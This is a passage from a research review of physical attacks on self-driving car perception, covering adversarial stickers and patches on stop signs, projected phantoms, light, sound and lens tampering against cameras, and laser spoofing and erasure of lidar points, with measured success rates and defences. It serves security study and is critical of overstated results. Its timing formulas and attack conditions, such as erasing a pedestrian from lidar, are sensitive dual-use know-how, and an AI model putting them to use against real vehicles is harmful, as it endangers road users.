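Two months later, Lu and colleagues printed three of their own patterns at full size, each optimised over many video frames to fool Faster R-CNN, and filmed them while driving past. The two milder patterns had worked digitally but had little effect in print. Faster R-CNN detected one of them in 65% of frames and the other in 43%, compared with 58% and 48% for ordinary signs nearby.

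The third and most extreme pattern did hide the sign, but only from a distance. Added up over all backgrounds and lighting conditions, their counts are:

| Distance to the sign | Frames with the altered sign detected | Frames with an ordinary sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

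The comparison probably understates how well the attack worked, since the ordinary signs were only two thirds as wide as the altered ones and so harder to find. The result is also nearly the reverse of the July one, because a pattern optimised for many views worked at medium and long range but failed close up, where the detector had the most detail.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) achieved a much stronger effect in *ShapeShifter*, which adapted EOT to the two stages of Faster R-CNN. The step that removes duplicate proposals has no usable gradient, so in each round they ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed and optimised the pattern against the second stage. Their loss averages the classification error over these proposals. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters intact so that people could still read it.

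For the road test, Chen and colleagues set up each printed sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair at 8 to 24 km/h, starting about 60 metres away. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It reacted to the printed signs as follows:

| Pattern | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to look like a person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
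| Designed to look like a sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| No particular target | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

One detection in 1,217 frames is too few for the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed, and it would give a tracker almost no data. This result is also the best evidence from this period that a printed pattern can keep working for most of a car's approach.

The patterns covered most of the sign, and Chen and colleagues expected people would probably notice them. Less conspicuous versions did much worse indoors. How well the patterns worked also depended heavily on the model. When the researchers ran seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted sign, six found a stop sign in all 15 and the seventh found one in 12. The person pattern transferred better, and two of the seven detectors found a stop sign in at most two of its photographs.

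The group behind RP2 also extended its method to detectors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, made three changes. The new loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any of the 1,805 boxes that YOLOv2 predicts. They moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation, because early patterns stopped working as soon as the sign changed position in the image. They also penalised abrupt colour changes, since pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance. The detectors then missed the sign in these shares of video frames:

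| Attack and location | YOLOv2 (%) | Faster R-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, indoors | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Poster over the whole sign, outdoors | 72.5 | 40.2 |
| Two stickers, indoors | 85.0 | 58.9 |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 63.5 | 18.9 |

Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the patterns only on YOLOv2, so the second column shows how well they transfer to Faster R-CNN. Even these figures may overstate the attack's success, because their version of Faster R-CNN reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, which makes a sign easier to hide.

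The videos began only 9 metres from the sign. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared can stop within 9 metres only if its speed is about 26 km/h or less. A faster car has to react farther from the sign, at distances the experiment did not cover. Eykholt and colleagues left tests from moving vehicles to future work and pointed out that a real system would base its decisions on a majority of predictions rather than a few frames.

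They also tried a fabrication attack, in which YOLOv2 detected stickers on a wall and a cupboard as stop signs. It worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, and was more sensitive to the surroundings and to camera movement than the hiding attack.

### Tests from 25 metres and on the road

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 metres, far enough for a car to brake gently from 44 km/h. Their hiding attack used patches that covered 20% to 25% of the sign, and it minimised

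α · C + β · p + c / Σ|v − v′|².

C is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, and p is the probability that the object is a stop sign. The vectors v and v′ summarise how the network's hidden layers respond to the unaltered and the altered sign. The third term shrinks as v and v′ move apart, so the attack disrupts the sign's features before they reach the final layer. The constants α, β and c set the weights.

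The second idea was to make the simulated views more realistic. Earlier attacks pasted the sign onto random backgrounds, but Zhao and colleagues searched the internet for photographs of roads and stop signs, and placed the altered sign where a real one would stand. On outdoor videos taken straight ahead, this raised the success rate against YOLOv3 from 31% to 53%, and adding the hidden-layer term raised it to 60%.

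How well a patch worked depended heavily on the sign's surroundings. One patch hid a sign on a pole from YOLOv3 in 92.4% of frames indoors but in only 53% outdoors. Without the pole, it hid the sign in 76.6% of outdoor frames. A detector seems to find a stop sign more easily when the sign is on a pole beside a road, so a test with a loose sign in a laboratory overstates the danger.

As in the December experiment by Lu and colleagues, hiding the sign worked better from far away. The average success rate was 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It was also higher from 60 degrees to the side (83%) than from straight ahead (60%). Zhao and colleagues credit their method for the result at wide angles, but part of it comes from the detector, YOLOv3, which found even the unaltered sign in only 72% of frames at 60 degrees and 20 to 25 metres.

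Their fabrication attack, a poster that the detector reports as a stop sign, had the opposite problem. It worked best close up and lost its effect at long range, where the camera captured too little of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues therefore nested one pattern inside another, so that the whole poster acts from far away and only its centre acts from nearby. In a pinhole camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 60 cm poster is 25 pixels wide at 24 metres, and so is its central 15 cm at 6 metres. Both patterns can therefore target the part of YOLOv3 that detects small objects, which is the easiest part to fool. On a cloudy day, the detector reported the false sign in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

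Finally, they filmed the signs from a car that started 25 metres away and either drove straight past or turned left at a crossroad. The per-frame success rates were:

| Attack and speed | Straight road (%) | Crossroad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75 | 64 |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72 | 60 |
| Fabrication, 6 km/h | 63 | 81 |
| Fabrication, 30 km/h | 76 | 78 |

Later authors cite the 72% success rate for hiding attacks at 30 km/h. Zhao and colleagues also say in their conclusion that the rate at this speed was over 72%, but it was 60% at the crossroad.

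Even the better success rate, 72%, doesn't show whether a car would stop. At 30 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 3 seconds, or 90 frames at 30 frames a second. With a 72% success rate, the detector still finds the sign in about 25 of those frames. If these detections are spread evenly, the tracker receives one every three or four frames from the start. If they all come at the end, the detector first finds the sign 7 metres away, but the car needs almost 12 metres to brake gently. Hiding worked better at long range, so the detections probably came mostly near the end, though the average alone can't confirm this.

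Zhao and colleagues also looked for the 100 consecutive frames (3.3 seconds) of outdoor video in which the attack did best at distances of more than 10 metres. For all but one of the patch styles they tried on YOLOv3, the detector missed the sign in at least 93 of these frames. The exception was a red patch, which was probably too similar to the sign's colour. A tracker has much more difficulty following a sign through such long gaps than through scattered misses, although these figures come from the attack's best stretches.

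How well the patches transferred again depended on the model used to optimise them. Outdoors, patches optimised on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, while patches optimised on YOLOv3 mostly did so in less than 20%. People drove the cars in all these experiments, so the effect on driving remained unknown until later tests ran the same stop-sign attacks in a full driving system.

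### Whether an attacker needs a pattern at all

By 2019, researchers had shown that printed patterns could fool a known detector for much of a car's approach to a stop sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions the point of such attacks, arguing that an attacker can more easily put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack the signs they should have. A self-driving car must therefore handle a missing stop sign safely, and if it does, hiding the sign achieves little.

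This is a strong argument against treating stop-sign attacks as a special danger. Its main weakness is that people may notice and report a covered sign sooner than one that seems to have graffiti on it. However, that advantage applies mainly to small stickers, which were the less reliable attack. The patterns that worked best in the parking lot were conspicuous. The argument is also weaker for other targets, such as pedestrians. An attacker can't knock over a pedestrian without being noticed, and a car can't assume that someone might be standing on every empty stretch of road.

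### Pedestrians and road posters in 2025

Recent work has moved towards such targets. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied patches that hide pedestrians and found that the usual measures exaggerate their success. Most papers count a detection as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 50 by 180 pixels, and a patch shrinks the detected box to the top 80 pixels. The IoU is then 4,000 / 9,000, or 0.44, so the attack counts as a success even though a car would still brake for the person.

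Cao and colleagues therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only if no detected box overlaps the true box at all. Their own attack lowers the product of a box's confidence scores and its IoU, because lowering the IoU alone left the person detectable. By this stricter measure, it succeeded up to 52% of the time on detectors not used to optimise it and up to 54% of the time on new image collections.

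Their measure has a loophole too, because it counts a whole image as a success if even one pedestrian in it is hidden. If a patch has an independent 10% chance of hiding each person, an image with five people counts as a success 41% of the time. But the attack counts as a failure if the detector draws a box around a neighbour who partly overlaps a hidden pedestrian.

Image size remains a problem for attackers. Researchers usually optimise patches on images about 600 pixels across, while driving datasets use images of 1,200 pixels or more, in which pedestrians fill a smaller part of the frame. Patches optimised on the smaller images often fail on the larger ones. Cao and colleagues reduced the problem by padding images during optimisation so that people kept a realistic size. Lu and colleagues had raised the same difficulty of scale in 2017.

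Wang, He and colleagues (2025) turned to fabrication in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*. Their method, AdvRoad, produces 2-by-4-metre posters that lie flat on the road and make camera-based 3D detectors report a vehicle there. Earlier posters of this kind had garish patterns that drivers would notice. AdvRoad trains an image generator to make posters that both look like photographs of road surface and trigger a false detection. A second stage adapts a poster to a particular scene. Following EOT, the optimisation averages over many scenes and poster positions.

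Wang and colleagues digitally inserted posters into images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted an attack as successful if a detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. Across six versions of three detectors, AdvRoad succeeded in 37% to 63% of attempts, compared with 1% to 8% for posters with random content.

A poster with an ordinary photograph of a vehicle is a more informative comparison, and it succeeded in 6% to 45% of attempts. Against one detector, the photograph did almost as well as AdvRoad, at 45% compared with 49%. These detectors sometimes mistake a flat picture of a car for a real one, so part of the weakness has little to do with adversarial optimisation. AdvRoad mainly adds a poster that people are less likely to notice and, on most of the detectors, a clearly higher success rate.

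A false vehicle this close would leave little time to react. Stopping within 10 metres from 50 km/h would require braking at almost 10 metres per second squared, about the limit of tyres on a dry road. But at that speed a car crosses the tested stretch, from 10 to 7 metres, in 0.2 seconds, or about six frames at 30 frames a second. Wang and colleagues expect driving software to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise, so a poster has to fool the detector in several frames in quick succession.

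## Attacks with projected light, lasers, sound and tape

A printed patch affects every car that passes and stays on the sign as evidence. An attacker can avoid both drawbacks by interfering with how the camera forms an image. Light falls on the sign, reflects off it and passes through the lens. The sensor collects this light for some milliseconds, and a processor turns it into an image. In some cameras, a stabiliser also corrects for shaking. Researchers have found ways to attack each of these steps.

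### Projecting a pattern onto a sign

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, hid stop signs from detectors by shining a pattern on them with an office projector. A projector can only add light, so it offers fewer colours than a printer. A sticker can turn a red surface black or white, but projected light on red paint mostly gives other shades of red. To learn which colours were possible, Lovisotto and colleagues projected 27 plain colours onto a sign, filmed the results and trained a small network P to predict the colour that the camera records. They then looked for the projected image w that minimises

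E[ J(f(t + m · P(x, w))) ] + λ · ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w).

Here x is the unaltered sign, m places it at a random size and angle, and t is a random road background. The detector is f, and J is the sum of its stop-sign probabilities over all boxes. As in the printed attacks that use EOT, E averages over the random views and TV penalises abrupt colour changes. The second term limits how much the sign changes. Since the gradient passes through P, the optimisation is limited to patterns that the projector can reproduce on that surface.

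The method depends on the surrounding light. The projector put about 800 lux of white light on the sign (lux measures the light that reaches a surface). That is almost seven times the surrounding light at 120 lux, a level typical of dusk, but on a sunny day of 18,000 lux it would add only about 4%. The loss that remained after optimisation rose accordingly:

| Surrounding light (lux) | Loss against YOLOv3 | Loss against Mask R-CNN |
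|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 180 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 440 | 1.44 | 4.24 |
| 600 | 1.80 | 5.92 |

At 120 lux indoors, YOLOv3 missed the sign in more than 99% of frames, at distances of up to 12 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees to either side. Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN, was more resistant at short range. It sometimes recognised a stop sign by its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern on the sign's face barely changes. It took 300 milliseconds to process each image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3.

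Lovisotto and colleagues then drove towards a sign on a private road just before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h, and filmed it with a phone inside the car. Both detectors missed the sign in over 77% of frames between 18 and 7 metres, even though the patterns came from the indoor tests. The test did not include driving software. At 15 km/h a car can brake gently to a stop within 3 metres, so a car that detected the sign at 7 metres could still have stopped. At 50 km/h it needs 32 metres, a distance the test did not cover.

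### Phantoms that made commercial cars brake

A projector can also make a system detect an object that isn't there, without any optimisation. *MobilBye* (2019) proposed fooling a commercial driver-assistance system with a projector carried by a drone, on the grounds that attacks requiring knowledge of the system's inner workings were impractical. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, extended the idea to two generations of the Tesla Model X and to the Mobileye 630, a unit that warns drivers of hazards. They use the term "phantom" for a flat image that such a system detects as a real object.

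In one test, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 29 km/h. The car displayed a pedestrian and braked to 23 km/h, even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors should have found nothing there. The January 2020 version of *Phantom of the ADAS* also reports that phantoms made a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

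Nassi and colleagues also measured how long a phantom had to appear to be recognised. They placed a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs onto it for between 1 and 24 frames of a 24-frame-per-second video, starting at different moments. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. An eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye unit, according to Vumetric's news digest *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020).

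If the Tesla's camera recorded 30 frames a second, 416 milliseconds would be about 12 frames. A tracker that waits for several detections in a row would cause a delay like this, but so would other kinds of filtering, and the researchers could not see inside the software.

In the last demonstration, Nassi and colleagues hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a television screen beside the car's path, with the screen standing in for a hacked billboard. Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Published accounts differ on how long the sign appeared. The researchers' project page gives 125 milliseconds, while a later description gives 500. The shorter time would be much harder for a driver to notice and is well below the 416 milliseconds at which recognition became reliable in the screen test.

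These are among the few camera attacks that researchers have tested on unmodified commercial cars, measuring how the car itself reacted. Like the plain photographs of vehicles in the AdvRoad test, phantoms contain no adversarial pattern, so training a detector on more such patterns would not necessarily help.

### Light aimed at the camera

An attacker can also shine light straight into the camera's lens instead of onto the sign. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tried this in a laboratory for their 2015 paper *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, using a Mobileye C2-270, an older driver-assistance camera. A camera reacts to bright light by shortening its exposure and lowering its gain, the amplification of the sensor's signal. Once both reach their limits, more light turns parts of the picture white and hides whatever is behind them.

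Petit and colleagues measured the correlation between the distributions of brightness in the image with the light off and on, where 1 means that the light made no difference. With a white spotlight at 2 metres, the correlation was 0.32 in a dark room but 0.93 in a room lit at 250 lux, which is far dimmer than daylight. A red laser was more effective, at 0.15, but its beam was only 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre, and the lens was about 5 millimetres wide. It would be difficult to keep such a narrow beam on the windscreen camera of a moving car.

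Their second attack used sudden changes of light, which the camera needs several frames to adapt to. They report that an array of infrared LEDs blinded it for 5.3 seconds, but the LEDs were on for about 5 of those seconds. The picture recovered 0.3 seconds after they were switched off, and a car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in that time. The camera did not recover from the laser. Petit and colleagues measured brightness rather than the share of objects the camera missed, but they mention that LEDs mounted on a vehicle stopped the unit from recognising it.

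Many camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which people can't see, so an infrared spot on a sign or a traffic light can appear in the image without a passenger noticing. A filter in front of the sensor blocks this light, but the camera then loses any night vision that relies on it.

Other attacks exploit the sensor's timing. Many sensors read an image row by row, so a light that flickers fast enough brightens some rows and leaves others dark. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that used these stripes to erase objects or fake traffic-light signals. The attacker first has to measure the timing of the particular camera model.

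Attackers can also exploit lens flare, in which reflections inside the lens create faint copies of a bright light elsewhere in the picture. *GhostImage* (2020) used a projector to give these copies an adversarial pattern, so the pattern appeared over an object the projector never lit. The attack fooled image classifiers in up to 100% of attempts, depending on the distance between projector and camera, but like the early stop-sign stickers, it was not designed for detectors.

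### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

A single exposure rarely captures both a dark road and bright headlights, so many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Short exposures keep detail in bright areas and long ones keep it in dark areas. Merging works only if the lighting stays the same across all the exposures.

Domeke and colleagues broke this assumption with a flashing light, in an attack they call FLASH. The extra light in exposure b is proportional to

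Q_b = E × (time the light is on during exposure b),

where E is the strength of the light at the camera, which falls with the square of the distance. Some sensors use exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A very short pulse at a random moment is then about 60 times as likely to fall in the longest exposure as in the shortest. The exposures no longer agree with one another, and the merged image may come out too bright, too dark or with little contrast. The attacker needs neither the exposure times nor the merging method, and doesn't have to synchronise the light with the camera.

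The researchers tested seven cameras indoors in low light, at a distance of 2 metres. They compared the flashing light with steady light of the same measured brightness. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, yet the median frame was brighter, so the brightness swung between extremes. On a Wyze security camera, 33.7% of frames were at least 80% darker. Two other cameras mostly produced brighter images.

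Part of the darkening comes from comparing FLASH with steady light. On the Wyze camera, steady light raised the median brightness value from 11.2 to 68.2, while FLASH left it at 9.0, only about 20% darker than the same scene with no added light. The camera's reaction is more convincing evidence. It switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the twenty trials with steady or irregularly flashing light. Still, merging exposures can't explain every effect, because a camera that took single exposures also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames.

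Domeke and colleagues also tested a car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using the cameras of a comma 3X device. The car was parked, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. With an object ahead, openpilot displayed a red path, meaning blocked, when there was no attack, but displayed no path under FLASH.

A traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of the frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. But a pedestrian became brighter and contrasted more with the background, although glare and a dark band covered part of the road. The researchers did not observe openpilot's detections or planning, so they could not tell why the path disappeared or what a moving car would have done.

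Distance and daylight severely limit the attack. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and a light that darkened the image by 55% at night changed it by only 2% in daytime. Newer sensors that capture bright and dark areas in a single exposure should be immune to the attack.

### Sound that blurs the picture

Some cameras measure their own movement with tiny motion sensors and shift the lens or the image to compensate. Sound at a suitable frequency makes parts of these sensors vibrate, so they register movement while the camera is still. The camera then compensates for this false movement, which blurs the picture.

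Ji, Cheng and colleagues turned this effect into an attack on computer vision in *Poltergeist* (2021). For a rough idea of its size, take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds. If the stabiliser compensates for a false rotation of one radian per second, the blur is

1,000 × 1 × 0.02 = 20 pixels.

A stop sign 40 metres away is only 19 pixels high, so a blur of this length would make it unrecognisable. Blur can also change shapes enough to make a detector mistake one object for another. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes optimising the sound for its effect on the vision model, and reports success against both object recognition and tracking. The attack works only if the camera's stabiliser relies on motion sensors and enough sound reaches them.

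### Tape on the lens

An attacker with brief access to a parked car can alter its camera's optics. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) demonstrated an early version of this attack by putting a translucent sticker with small dots on a lens. The dots appeared as faint, blurry spots in the image and made a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints.

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026) covered cameras and lidars with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. They tested the attack in a laboratory and on a real autonomous research vehicle. The detectors still found objects with nearly the same confidence, but in the wrong places. A shift of 20 degrees makes a car 10 metres straight ahead appear about 3.5 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. At 30 metres the error is about 10 metres.

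This shift disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar-based estimates of the vehicle's own movement. Calipari and colleagues warn that it could send a car into the opposite lane. Checking confidence scores would miss the attack, and so would a tracker that looks only for sudden jumps, because the error is the same in every frame. But the film stays on the sensor, where a mechanic can find it.

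### Timing, range and daylight compared with printed patches

The main advantage of light and sound over a printed patch is that the attacker can control the timing. A patch on a stop sign may fail in scattered frames, and the attacker can't choose which. A projector can stay off until a particular car approaches, then run continuously for long enough that the tracker drops the object. A screen can also show a patch for only a few frames, which is useful for attacks that mislead a tracker instead of hiding an object from it.

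Printed patches still work from farther away. In the parking-lot test by Chen and colleagues, printed signs fooled Faster R-CNN during approaches from about 60 metres. Lovisotto and colleagues started their moving-camera tests of projected patterns only 18 metres away, and Petit and colleagues never placed their lights more than 2 metres away. A car first attacked at such short range has usually detected the sign already, and its tracker may retain the detection.

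An attacker in a vehicle just ahead could avoid this problem by keeping a constant short distance, as Petit and colleagues suggested. The attacker would then have to keep the light on target while both vehicles move, which none of these experiments tried.

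## False and missing lidar points: attacks with lasers

A lidar treats any strong enough pulse as an echo, so an attacker can corrupt its readings with a second laser without changing anything in the road scene. The first spoofing experiments, in 2015, produced false points. Later experiments also erased real points, including all those from a pedestrian.

### How a delay becomes a distance

By the lidar's distance formula, R = c · τ / 2, each additional 100 nanoseconds of delay moves a point away by

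3 × 10⁸ m/s × 100 × 10⁻⁹ s / 2 = 15 metres.

Suppose an attacker places a laser 10 metres from a lidar. A lidar pulse reaches the laser after 33 nanoseconds. If the laser fires back immediately, its pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fired, and the lidar records a point 10 metres away. If the attacker delays the pulse by 100 nanoseconds, the point appears 25 metres away.

A false point at 5 metres is harder to produce. The attacker's pulse has to reach the lidar 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. The trip alone takes that long, so the attacker's laser must fire at the same moment as the lidar. The attacker therefore has to predict the lidar's pulses instead of reacting to them. This is possible with older spinning lidars because they fire in a fixed sequence, which manufacturers often publish.

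Petit and colleagues, who also blinded a camera in their 2015 paper, made a lidar report a wall at the wrong distance by delaying a copy of the signal from the wall, according to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). Their false points always lay farther away than the attacker's equipment. Shin, Kim and colleagues overcame this limit in 2017 by timing their pulses for the lidar's later firing cycles. They used a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar with 16 beams that became the standard target for such research. Shin and Kim's team could produce at most ten false points, all in one horizontal line, according to Cao, Zhou and colleagues in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019).

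### A false car made of 60 points

Ten points in a line do not resemble a car, so Cao and colleagues increased the number to about 100, spread over all 16 of the lidar's beams and a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They could produce about 60 of these points reliably with a real laser, but only tried this indoors. To test the effect on driving software, they inserted the recorded points into scans from a drive in California and ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the altered scans.

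Apollo reported no obstacle, even when the points were moved to 100 other directions or arranged in 100 random shapes. At 5 metres, a strip 8 degrees wide is 70 centimetres across, less than half the width of a car.

Cao and colleagues then optimised the points against Apollo's detector, to which they had white-box access. This detector flattens the point cloud into a bird's-eye grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes each cell by eight numbers, such as how many points it contains and how high the highest one is. For each cell, the network then estimates the probability that it belongs to an obstacle (objectness) and its confidence in the detection (positiveness). The attack minimises

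L = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · M,

summed over all cells, where M gives the most weight to cells near the spot where the false obstacle should appear. An attacker with a laser can't place every point freely, so the optimiser could only rotate the recorded group of points around the lidar, move it nearer or farther and stretch its height. The loss has many small dips in which gradient steps get stuck. Starting from many different positions raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3% on average over attacks of different sizes. With 60 points, it reached about 75%.

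Apollo flattens the point cloud into a grid, which discards much of the information about height. This helped the attack because Apollo grouped the false points with real reflections from the road surface. In one case, 20 injected points produced a false obstacle that contained 283 points in Apollo's output.

A tracker requires the false car to persist, so Cao and colleagues tested persistence by inserting the patterns that had worked, unchanged, into the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds. With 60 points, Apollo still reported an obstacle in more than 75% of these scans on average. If each scan had an independent 75% chance, a tracker that requires three detections in a row would have a 42% chance of getting them in the first three scans, and more chances in the scans that follow. However, this test assumes that the laser reproduces the same points in every scan while the car moves.

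In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. Another kept the car waiting at a traffic light that had turned green. Stopping as quickly as in the first test would require braking at 12 metres per second squared, more than tyres can normally deliver. The simulator has no physics engine and assumes that the car does exactly what the software plans, so the test shows only that the software decided to brake hard.

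### Why so few points pass for a car

A real car 5 to 8 metres away reflects about 2,000 points, over thirty times as many as the false car. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why detectors accepted the false car anyway. Real cars can also produce few points when another object blocks most of the laser beams, or when the car is far away and the beams have spread out. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors had learned to accept cars with few points without checking whether they were blocked or far away.

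Researchers took the points of 100 partly blocked cars from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and moved them to a spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the lidar, with nothing in between. Apollo, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every one of these cars, and for 99.5% of them the confidence changed by less than 10%. The same happened with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away.

An attacker can therefore copy the points of a blocked or distant car, or compute them from a 3D model, and needs no access to the detector. This black-box attack succeeded over 80% of the time against all three detectors when the pattern had more than 60 points. None of 20 patterns that the earlier white-box method optimised against Apollo fooled either of the other two detectors.

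Most of these tests inserted points digitally into single KITTI scans. Sun and colleagues produced only two of the patterns with a real laser, in a laboratory, and then inserted the recorded points into KITTI scans. These two patterns succeeded in 75% to 98% of scans, depending on the detector. Sun and colleagues did not measure how long a false car would last, but the patterns don't depend on the rest of the scene, so they would probably keep working from scan to scan if the laser stayed on target.

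### CARLO, a check on the physics

Training detectors on false cars lowered the attack's success rate against PointPillars only from 83.6% to 70.1%, and detection of the most heavily blocked real cars fell by more than 10%. Sun and colleagues therefore added CARLO, a separate check that examines each detected car after the detector has finished.

CARLO relies on the fact that a real car stops most of the laser beams that reach it, whereas most beams pass straight through a false one and hit whatever is behind. For each box, it considers all beams that point towards the box and computes

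g = points behind the box / all points from these beams.

If 1,000 beams point towards a false car made of 60 points and the other 940 return from the background, the ratio g is 0.94. For a solid car, g should be close to zero, but reflections from the ground make real and false cars harder to tell apart. CARLO uses this ratio to accept or reject the clear cases and passes the rest to a slower test, which divides the box into 25 cm cubes and measures the share that the beams have crossed. The two steps together take about 8.5 milliseconds per car, compared with 100 for the slower test alone.

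CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars it rejected were false, and the real ones it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. A retrained detector that also processes the scene from the lidar's viewpoint cut the rate further, to 2.3%, though it found real cars slightly less often.

Both defences depend on the attacker having few points. Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker who could inject around 1,500 realistic ones would leave software nothing to distinguish, and that the car should then simply brake. Attackers soon had that many. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, produced thousands of points with an improved laser system:

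| Work | False points | Horizontal angle |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | up to 10 | one line of points |
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | about 100, of which 60 reliable | 8° |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | up to 200 | 10° |
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | thousands | about 45° |
| Real car at 5–8 metres, for comparison | about 2,000 | about 15° |

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates lidar attacks over time, likewise treats thousands of injected points per scan as a realistic threat. But an attacker also has to put the points in the right places, and newer lidars make this much harder.

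### Erasing a pedestrian

The 2022 attack used its points to hide real objects. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) calls hiding the more dangerous kind of attack because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

The attack exploits two ordinary features of lidar systems. When several echoes of one pulse return, a spinning lidar usually keeps only the strongest. The sensor or the driving software then discards points closer than a minimum distance, typically less than a metre, partly because many of them are reflections from the car itself. The attacker sends a strong pulse that arrives almost immediately after the lidar fires. The lidar keeps this pulse instead of the pedestrian's echo, and the resulting point is then discarded as too close, leaving no point for the pedestrian.

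If the minimum distance is 90 centimetres, the false pulse has to arrive within 6 nanoseconds. It can arrive at any moment within that time, so the attacker needs less control over individual points than to draw a false car. The attack also requires no knowledge of the detector.

The width of the erased region is

w = 2d · sin(θ/2),

where d is the distance to the object and θ the angle that the attack covers. At 20 metres, 5 degrees are enough to erase a region 1.7 metres wide. Detectors usually fail before every point has gone. In simulated attacks on 100 recorded pedestrians, it took 8 degrees to erase them all completely, but the average confidence fell below Apollo's threshold at 3 degrees and below that of PointPillars at 2 degrees. For cars, the corresponding angles were 24, 15 and 6 degrees.

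The tests with a real laser were at short range. Indoors, with the lidar 2.5 metres away, the attack reliably erased everything within about 45 degrees. Outdoors, it worked at up to 10 metres but grew weaker with distance and in daylight. In one outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a parked car, 4 metres in front of it, and all of the pedestrian's points disappeared for about 17 seconds. At ten scans a second, that is roughly 170 scans in a row, a much longer gap than a tracker normally bridges.

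A moving car was harder to attack. Cao and colleagues drove one at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres away while a camera-guided mount aimed the laser at the lidar. The attack erased all of the cone's points 83.6% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 92.7%, which also counts cases in which up to a tenth of the points remained. The drive takes 3.6 seconds, or 36 scans, so about six scans would still contain some of the cone. Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to imprecise aim. At this speed a car can brake gently to a stop in about 30 centimetres, so the test is evidence that the laser can follow a moving lidar, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the attack would be at normal speeds.

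In a simulator, Apollo drove at up to 32 km/h towards a pedestrian or a stationary car. It collided even in some runs where the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the drive. But the simulated attack erased every point in its region and began when the car was 20 to 50 metres from the obstacle, while the real laser had worked only up to 10 metres from the lidar in outdoor tests. Without an attack, Apollo stopped more than 10 metres short, so an attacker beside the obstacle would need a longer range than those tests had demonstrated.

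CARLO does not protect against this attack, because it checks only for false objects. It even helps the attacker slightly. When only a few of a pedestrian's points remain, PointPillars may still detect the person, but CARLO sometimes rejects the sparse detection as false. With CARLO, the attacker had to erase an average of 2.7 degrees to hide a pedestrian, compared with 3.3 without it.

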